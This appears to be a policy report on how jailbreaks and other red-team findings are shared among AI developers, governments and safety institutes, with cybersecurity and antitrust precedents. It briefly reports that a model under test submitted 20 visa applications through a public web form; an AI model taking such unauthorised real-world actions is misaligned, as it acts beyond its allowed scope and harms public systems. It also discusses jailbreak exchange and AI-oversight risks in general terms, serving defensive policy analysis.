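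Members of Congress have criticised the administration's wider approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker reports in *As AI models break free* (2026). Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models under the executive order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

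Others think the system is less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions for reviewing models before release. The order rules out a mandatory licence, yet later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

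In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October, and it was unclear whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No report of the framework's release had appeared by early December.

### Where findings go inside the US government

When a developer shares a weakness with one US agency, other agencies are likely to learn of it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST announced a multi-agency task force in connection with its testing in May, and the framework also involves several agencies. Sharing across agencies can be useful, since a biologist at one and a network specialist at another may recognise different dangers in the same result, but it also gives more people access to the attack.

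In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their AI models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties.

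Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

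It is unclear whether a company must report a jailbreak that only its own testers have used. If so, findings the company could previously keep in-house would go to a system built by a senior Pentagon official. A duty that applied to every developer would not discourage firms from joining the FMF's exchange, but firms might search less thoroughly for weaknesses if they had to report every one they found.

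Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the task force has also discussed getting companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports could help developers, because a victim may see an attack that the developer's own monitoring missed. But the government would have to pass the information on, and there is no public rule on when it would do so.

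### What one institute can tell another

The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share research insights and model access, and exchange staff. The UK AI Safety Institute's public summary, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, doesn't cover how they would handle a jailbreak that a developer had not yet fixed. Both institutes receive some findings directly, so neither has to pass them to the other. For example, the organisers of the second attack competition sent every successful attack to UK AISI and CAISI.

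Other countries have less direct access. Institutes similar to UK AISI now exist in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and belong to an international network. At their first meeting, its members agreed to share test results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests how to decide what is appropriate. An institute would first ask whether sharing would be useful, then check whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone misuse AI or build more capable models. The table gives Thurnherr's advice for the kinds of information closest to red-team findings.

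| Information | Share with the network? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluations and definitions of an incident | Yes, by default | Little risk |
| Testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect | Yes, by default | Little risk |
| Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Case by case | Attackers could use them |
| Results of tests on a model that is now public | Case by case | The developer may object to the detail |
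| Results before the model's release | No, by default | A leak could help commercial or foreign rivals |
| Access to an unreleased model | No, by default | The same risk, and loss of the developer's trust |
| Reports of cyber incidents at a developer | No, by default | They could help someone steal a model |

Different parts of Developer A's finding would fit different rows, although Thurnherr doesn't discuss jailbreaks as a separate category. If UK AISI discovered A's jailbreak before launch, it would at first share nothing with the network. After launch, it could consider sharing the success rates and a general description. The working prompts would still need a separate decision, since they are a method for getting dangerous help from the model.

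This caution delays the warning until attackers can also use the model. The delay matters less for repairing A's own model, which foreign institutes cannot do. But they could use the prompts to test models made in their own countries. If the attack also worked on a model from Mistral AI, a French developer, the French institute could press the company to fix it.

The need to keep companies' trust is the hardest obstacle to remove. An institute that shares too widely could lose access to the next model, because developers do not have to provide it. Thurnherr points out that this concern would weaken if governments gained the power to demand information, and suggests that an institute might share the most sensitive material with a few trusted allies instead of the whole network. The proposal depends on judgements about broad categories, and Thurnherr doesn't measure how often shared information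 leaks or how much other institutes gain from receiving it.

### Britain loses access for 17 days

Even the two closest institutes cannot rely on such an arrangement. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

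Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the administration's reason was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that the developers were American. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to certain US organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

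The security argument has some merit if a model can find software flaws faster than US agencies can patch them. But reviewing models one country at a time uses up the time a developer has to change its safeguards. Letting both institutes test at the same time would avoid the delay but put another copy of the model at risk.

The administration reversed the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, said that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the institute had regained access after 17 days. UK AISI can still receive US models before release, but only when a developer agrees, and a new request from Washington could stop this access again.

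### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, is a wider attempt at cooperation. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it as weak.

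Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), an article in Turkish, lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Others may still join.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither Britain nor Amazon was on the list. So only three of the FMF's six members had made the promise, and neither of the governments whose institutes do most of the testing described so far had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic can still alert those governments through their existing arrangements. How much the signatories have promised depends on what counts as a serious incident. If it means an attack that has caused harm, they could keep a dangerous jailbreak to themselves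 until somebody used it to cause harm.

### What developers fear and the public cannot see

Developers have reason to worry about how a government will protect and use what they provide. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could create a target for hackers. It also expects companies that take part in reviews to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. The access logs and secure storage in the US framework would reduce the risk of a leak, but authorised testers could still remember how an attack works.

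A finding can also lead to restrictions, as Amazon's report on Fable 5 did. Officials would reasonably say that they need to act when a model is dangerous. CNAS proposed a standing process for checking such reports before officials act, which would reassure developers more than a promise never to intervene.

Another concern is that red-team findings could inform military use. A test showing that a model without safeguards can break into a network is a safety warning, but a military buyer can also learn from it what the model could do. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

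Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern concrete. SecureWorld reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute shows that a developer may be reporting its model's weaknesses to a government that is also pressing it to loosen safeguards, though not that any agency has used a red-team finding in a military operation. A clear rule limiting findings to defensive uses would help, but developers would have trouble checking whether agencies followed it in classified work.

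The public has less information than either side. CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. The public cannot tell from these figures how many weaknesses developers fixed, how long repairs took or whether anyone retested them.

The US order allows agencies to share their benchmark assessments with researchers, so academic defenders could receive some of the missing evidence. But the agencies decide whether to share them, and because the framework is unpublished, university groups have no public procedure for requesting an assessment.

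## The record of older sharing schemes in cybersecurity and online terrorism

The AI channels are new, and the companies and governments that run them publish few figures. Similar schemes in cybersecurity and online terrorism have run for a decade or more, and government auditors have counted the participants in one of them and how much they shared.

The oldest of these schemes are industry groups called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which American companies began to form in the late 1990s. A bank that detects an attack sends its ISAC the technical traces, such as the network address the attack came from. Staff at the centre can remove the bank's name, add what they know about the attacker and send a warning to the other members, who then search their own systems for the same traces. An ISAC can also pass such information between its members and the government.

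### From a policy statement to a law

Company lawyers had been warning clients that exchanging threat information with competitors might break antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce that law, tried to reassure them by jointly declaring that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

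Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains why the statement was not enough. It gave two federal agencies' view, but it could not stop a private company from suing or protect anyone from claims under state law.

Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", which describe a threat or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which detect or block one. They can share with the government or with each other. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, companies that do so get several protections besides the one from antitrust law:

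- The act limits their liability if someone sues them over the sharing.
- Agencies do not have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, which normally lets the public request government records.
- A company keeps its legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of advice from its lawyers, in what it shares.
- Regulators face limits on using the information against the company.

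To receive the protections, companies must share for a cybersecurity purpose and in the way the act prescribes, and must first remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Sharing remains voluntary.

The Just Security article argues that the act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed, but made the limits far clearer. Its writers helped develop a proposed exemption for AI companies modelled on the act, so they have an interest in presenting it as a good precedent.

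It is unclear whether the act already covers jailbreaks. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which seems to include jailbreaks. But the threat must be to an information system's security. In the invented case, Developer A's jailbreak might qualify because it gets a chatbot to help break into computer networks. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon fits the definition less well because it endangers people rather than computers.

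Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks there is a good argument that the act's definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to update them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Writers in Just Security think the act does not cover current AI risks. A cautious lawyer at an AI company would probably not rely on it.

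### Whether the act is still in force

In early December 2026 the act was in force under a third extension, due to end on 11 December. Congress had given the act ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) records that Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, through 30 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that a second extension ran to 30 September 2026.

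Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again. If the act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected.

Few people oppose the act itself. The White House wants a ten-year renewal, and banks and utilities have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A draft federal AI bill from June 2026 would do the same (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

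Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the law. He wants it to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, to lead the committee in 2027. She has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so the deadlock may end then.

### Use of the government's sharing programme

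The act required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving threat information from companies. The resulting service, Automated Indicator Sharing, is free and has run since 2016. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency operates it. Participants' computers receive threat indicators in a standard format, and participants can send in their own.

The department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), has reviewed the programme every two years. The table gives its figures, most of them from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

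| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, although companies had the same legal protection throughout. The volume of shared indicators changed even more, mostly because of two participants. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators left. In March 2024 a cybersecurity company joined and added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two main feeds. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

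The volumes are also unreliable. They include an indicator more than once if it appears in more than one feed. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that when auditors tried to check the totals for 2019 and 2020, the agency gave them contradictory and incomplete documents. Agency staff could not query the databases without a contractor's help.

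Most participants received indicators but contributed none. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants contributed indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018.

The auditors' explanations are mainly practical. In the 2020 review, 11 of 17 participants complained that the indicators lacked context. A company that receives a suspicious network address needs to know how the attacker used it and whether the attacker still does. Otherwise the company may block a harmless address, and some participants did receive such false alarms. Smaller organisations could describe an attack in an email but had no staff to convert it into the programme's format.

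The agency also neglected the programme. In 2017 and 2018 the programme had no dedicated staff, and the share of time its manager spent on it fell from 50% to 20%. In 2025 the auditors again found that the agency had done too little to recruit participants, and the service cost an average of $1 million a month to run.

These figures probably exaggerate the overall decline in sharing, because some organisations get the same indicators through an ISAC or a commercial service and do not count as participants. The Treasury's security centre, for example, chose a commercial service over a direct connection. For the 2025 review, the auditors asked 135 private participants for feedback. The ten who replied found the programme useful, but satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply.

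The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is more positive. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025) says the act led to automated sharing tools and contributed to the exchange of information. It adds that companies and other outside organisations had no readily available way to share before the act. That seems too strong, since ISACs had existed for more than 15 years by then.

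The agency's sharing of classified information more closely resembles the closed channels in AI. Through a separate programme, it sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023. It then stopped because it decided that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. The Treasury told auditors that classification made information from other agencies much harder to act on, and that declassified versions often arrived without context. An AI developer could have the same trouble if a government agency warned it that its model had a dangerous weakness but could not show it the prompts that revealed the weakness.

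### Whether legal protection causes sharing

Legal protection alone does not seem to be enough to get companies to share. In the repeated exchanges described earlier, firms share in order to keep receiving. Automated Indicator Sharing gave its feeds to participants whether or not they contributed, so a company could skip the work of contributing and lose nothing. Some participants may also have had nothing original to offer.

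The act did not even remove the fears it addressed. About ten years after Congress passed it, the Justice Department reported that some companies still thought sharing might raise antitrust problems, and that others expected trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement. These findings appear in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by inspectors general from seven parts of the government.

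For about six weeks in autumn 2025, the lapse left companies with no assurance of protection for new sharing, which gives some evidence of how much the protections matter. CNAS (2026) found that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the centre for the health care industry, noticed that companies were less willing to give information to the federal government. Software companies consulted their lawyers more before sharing. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said some organisations stopped sharing altogether until the protections returned.

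Companies were also unsure about their position in the ISACs. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) says the renewal resolved this doubt. Yet Daniel, whose members routinely share threat information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that the lack of a long-term law had not brought "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing.

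None of these people published counts from before and during the lapse. The federal government was also partly shut down at the time, which could explain why Health-ISAC received less information from agencies. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, possibly retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. A permanent repeal might have done more damage.

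Legal protection probably speeds up sharing among companies that already want to share, and makes it easier for newcomers to start. A similar law for AI developers could shorten the legal review before one developer warns another, but it would give developers little reason to report failures they would rather hide.

### Fingerprints of terrorist material

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database to help them find terrorist images and videos, while European governments were pressing them to remove such material faster. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the database. Dozens of companies have since joined the forum.

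The database holds fingerprints, also called hashes, of images and videos rather than the files themselves. A fingerprint is a string of characters that software calculates from a file. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's fingerprint and a label describing the content. Other members compare that fingerprint with those of the files their users upload. The software can recognise a slightly altered copy, but nobody can watch the video from its fingerprint. After a match, each company applies its own rules and may remove the post, send it to a reviewer or leave it up.

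In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shootings live on Facebook. Users then uploaded copies of the video, and Facebook reported that it removed 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. It shared fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions with the other companies.

So the companies could share quickly in an emergency, but one fingerprint did not catch every edited copy. Facebook's figures cover only its own service, so they do not show how many copies other companies blocked using the fingerprints they received. The forum's transparency reports have the same weakness. They give the number of fingerprints in the database and the share in each category, but these figures do not show how much material companies removed as a result.

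Outsiders cannot check whether the entries are correct. A researcher with the whole database would see strings of characters and could not tell a recruitment video from a journalist's footage of a war crime. Civil liberties groups have warned that one company's mistake could lead many others to remove the same legitimate post. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" because a few large companies can set the limits of speech for everyone without answering for it. In 2021 BSR, a consultancy the forum had hired to assess its effects on human rights, recommended more openness about the database.

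The forum replies that it does not hold the original material, that a match does not force any member to remove a post, and that members can object to a fingerprint they think is wrong. It has also published more about its categories. These are reasonable safeguards against one company imposing its decisions on the rest. But only employees of member companies can object, and a user whose post is removed may never learn that a shared fingerprint was the cause.

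An exchange of jailbreaks could spread errors in a similar way. If Developer A wrongly labels a harmless chemistry question as an attack, and Developers B and C train their filters on it, all three chatbots may refuse students who ask about the subject. Academic defenders could look for such refusals by sending the chatbots harmless questions, but they could not trace them to A's mistake without seeing the shared data.

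### Why jailbreaks are harder to share

Network addresses and fingerprints are much safer and simpler to exchange than jailbreaks, so the older schemes had an easier task.

| | Network address | Content fingerprint | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a recipient does with it | Blocks the address | Compares it with uploads | Tests it on its own model, then trains the model or a filter |
| What an attacker gains from a leak | A warning to change address | Very little | A working attack |
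| What one item protects against | One address, until the attacker moves | One file and close copies | Possibly a whole family of attacks |
| What it reveals about the sender | That someone attacked it | What someone posted on its service | That its own safeguards failed |

If few companies contributed network addresses even with full legal protection, a similar law probably would not persuade AI developers to volunteer their worst jailbreaks. A jailbreak reveals more about the sender's failings than a network address does, and it does more harm if it leaks.

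AI developers are better placed in other ways. They do not need to exchange millions of items, because Peng and colleagues found that one good example may be enough to train a filter against a family of attacks. All six FMF members have staff who can understand a jailbreak and use it, whereas many small organisations in the government's programme lacked staff who could do the same with network threats. A developer can also send the prompts, the model's answers and the test conditions together, which gives the recipient the context that many indicators lacked.

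Either kind of channel is at risk if it depends on one contributor. In a group of six, one company with a large red team might supply most of the jailbreaks, and the exchange could shrink suddenly if that company left. The total number of jailbreaks shared would not show this dependence. The 2024 total for Automated Indicator Sharing would have hidden the same problem if the auditors had not also reported one company's share.

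### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC) to help companies in critical infrastructure share information about threats to AI security. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. No launch or member list was publicly known by early December 2026, so the AI-ISAC is probably not yet operating.

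In June 2026, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and mentioned established ISACs but not an AI-ISAC. The record of Automated Indicator Sharing gives this advice some support. The department responsible for that programme would also be in charge of an AI-ISAC, and it took years to address the programme's lack of staff and participants. Daniel says the department's cybersecurity agency has since been issuing fewer alerts because of cuts in money and staff.

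The AI-ISAC would do little about jailbreaks unless AI developers joined it. An electricity company can watch for attacks that use AI, but it cannot fix a developer's model.

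## Antitrust law and exchanges between competitors

No US law forbids an AI developer from warning a rival about a security flaw. The legal difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any deal between companies, so courts have had to decide which agreements restrict competition enough to be illegal.

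A company acting alone cannot violate section 1. If Developer A postpones a model because its own red team found something alarming, it has made no agreement, even if Developer B then does the same. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. If A and B discussed a jailbreak on Monday and both postponed their next models on Friday, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to wait. This risk makes company lawyers wary of conversations that are harmless in themselves.

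### Two ways to judge an agreement

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the companies made the agreement, the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output (what companies develop, make or sell) ordinarily get the same treatment because they so often harm competition.

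One exception is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), which Felstead quotes on this point. The Supreme Court weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation, but it still struck the limit down.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then try to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. If that doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. The process can take years, and the outcome depends heavily on the facts.

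Courts do not automatically count safety as a benefit. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers that share jailbreaks can argue that customers get a more secure product, which is the kind of benefit courts accept. A joint pause in development is harder to defend, because its supporters have to argue that competition is the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

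### A jailbreak, a test standard and a delayed release

Sending a rival a jailbreak is the safest of the three. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that competition suffered because B repaired its model sooner. The risk lies mostly in what else A tells B. If A mentions that the attack also works on a model it will release in March, or what its new classifier costs to run, B could use that information to set its own prices or launch date. A and B would also take a greater risk if they agreed on how to respond, for instance by refusing the same requests, because customers would then have less choice.

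Common test standards usually fall under the rule of reason too. They can help competition by letting customers compare models, but they can harm it if large developers write a test that small ones cannot afford to run. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with AI safety under current law.

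The antitrust risk for the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning would depend largely on what happens when a model fails a test. If the body only publishes the result, each developer still decides whether to release the model, and customers decide whether to buy it. If members have promised not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit output.

An agreement to delay releases carries the greatest antitrust risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk. A formal agreement to stop could be illegal per se. In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the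 same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one firm's failed test would still delay another firm's product.

Developers that want a pause to hold would add commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The notification in the scheme is itself a red-team finding that one competitor sends to another. A developer can reduce its antitrust risk by sending the finding and letting the recipient decide how to respond.

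### Why company lawyers are cautious

Even a small chance of losing an antitrust case can deter a company, because the penalties are heavy. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them $10 million can collect $30 million plus their lawyers' fees. State attorneys general can also sue, and they do not have to follow federal enforcement policy. In the repeated exchange described earlier, these risks and the legal review they require raise the cost of sharing each finding.

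In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, saying that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the agencies issued no replacement and encouraged businesses to read the statutes and court decisions.

AI developers probably lost less from the withdrawal than it might seem. The guidelines never mentioned AI safety. They described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object to a collaboration, but the main one applied only if participants together held no more than 20% of the market, and the six FMF members probably hold far more. The guidelines did give lawyers a method for analysing an exchange and some reassurance that the agencies saw value in collaboration.

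Companies can still ask the government about a specific plan. The Justice Department answers in a business review letter and the FTC in an advisory opinion. Writers in Just Security object that both often take months, which is too slow if a jailbreak needs fixing within a week. But a group such as the FMF could ask about its standing procedure rather than each finding. It would then wait only once, and the answer could apply to later exchanges of the same kind. A business review letter would state only how the department intended to enforce the law, and would not stop a private lawsuit.

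Another option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research. Felstead explains that courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and that a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual losses, which would be $10 million in the example above. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output. Just Security adds that companies have to notify the government of a formal arrangement, which rarely suits researchers who just want to call a counterpart at another company.

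The amount of sharing these fears prevent is hard to measure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have named antitrust law as an obstacle, and Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. In a 2024 analysis, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal departments would allow little contact between ordinary employees at different firms.

These accounts are plausible, but a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing failure can also use antitrust law as an excuse. In the economic models, developers have reasons to withhold findings even without antitrust law. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part. The FMF's agreement also shows that lawyers will approve a narrow exchange once they have had time to define it, although that took about a year.

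### The 2026 consultation

On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should issue new guidelines and which subjects and technologies most needed explaining. They suggested algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. The announcement did not mention AI safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal in 2024, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment".

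The agencies extended the consultation deadline from 24 April to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Several organisations used the consultation to ask for guidance on AI security, including the research institute RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute.

The consultation had produced no published guidelines by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising them in July. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

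Guidance on sharing red-team findings could be short and still be useful. The agencies could say that they do not expect to challenge exchanges of prompts, model answers, success rates and fixes, provided the companies do not discuss prices, customers or launch dates and each decides alone how to respond. A lawyer could turn that into a checklist for engineers. Guidance on joint delays would be much harder to write, and a court might not follow it.

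### Distillation as a test case

The most detailed public evidence that antitrust law has limited information sharing between competitors concerns adversarial distillation, the practice of prompting a rival's model and training another model on its answers, in breach of the rival's terms of service. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges of prompts and answers.

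The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked ordinary on their own. A copier can also spread its activity across several developers, each of which sees only part of it. CNAS has suggested that developers share details of suspicious accounts, their network origins, patterns of behaviour and fingerprints of the prompts.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. Meserole, the FMF's director, later told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

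Both accounts can be true. Bloomberg described efforts to detect distillation, and Meserole's answer implies that members had cautiously discussed detection. They may have compared general warning signs without sharing lists of accounts. Just Security's claim that US companies "are not collaborating with each other" to stop distillation is consistent with this if it refers to countermeasures, but is too broad if it includes detection. It is unclear what data the companies exchanged. Meserole wanted clearer antitrust guidance, so had reason to stress the legal obstacles, but the FMF's members could have contradicted the testimony.

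The members' caution about countermeasures has a legal basis. A member that learns from another how to recognise a copier can still decide for itself what to do. But if several members agree to close a particular company's accounts, that company could accuse them of a boycott. The risk is greater if they agree to limit the release of their new models, because that would be an agreement to restrict output. Just Security argues that such a limit might be needed, because a copier shut out of one member's best model could learn nearly as much from another member's similar model.

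An important difference between distillation and jailbreaks is that those who distill a model compete with its developer. Meserole testified that US models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. A longer lead may be good for national security, but it also protects the leading companies' revenue and would hurt customers who like cheap open-weight models. Fixing a jailbreak doesn't shut anyone out of the market. The caution over distillation is therefore weak evidence that antitrust law stops developers from sharing jailbreaks, which FMF members already do.

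### The bill of July 2026

Two senators and two members of the House, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill on 23 July to remove some of this uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* contains two exemptions from antitrust law. One covers exchanges of information or assistance, such as software, data or staff. The other covers agreements to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. Both apply only to the potential for AI to do one of six things:

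- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be distilled or turned into a weapon by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- give substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or switch off the AI
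- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries

A company must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks, though the definition allows other purposes to make up an insubstantial part of what it does. A company that receives information must use it only for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The FMF's nine permitted uses would help a member show compliance, but the member would also need internal controls, such as restricting who can open the files.

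The exemption is an affirmative defence. A plaintiff can still sue, and the company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. A firm with good records would probably win, but it might spend a long time in court first. Under the bill, the exemption for exchanges does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or exchanging information about prices or costs.

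Companies that want to delay a release together must first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill requires notice only for delays and other restrictions, so one company could send another a jailbreak without telling the department, although Schiff's office describes the duty as applying to "any coordinated action". The department can ask a court to stop companies that fail to prove their defence. It can also stop companies that acted in good faith if it shows that their actions would probably increase the listed risks overall, for example because a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead.

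| | Present law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a rival a jailbreak | Rule of reason; probably legal | Protected if it concerns a listed risk; no notice |
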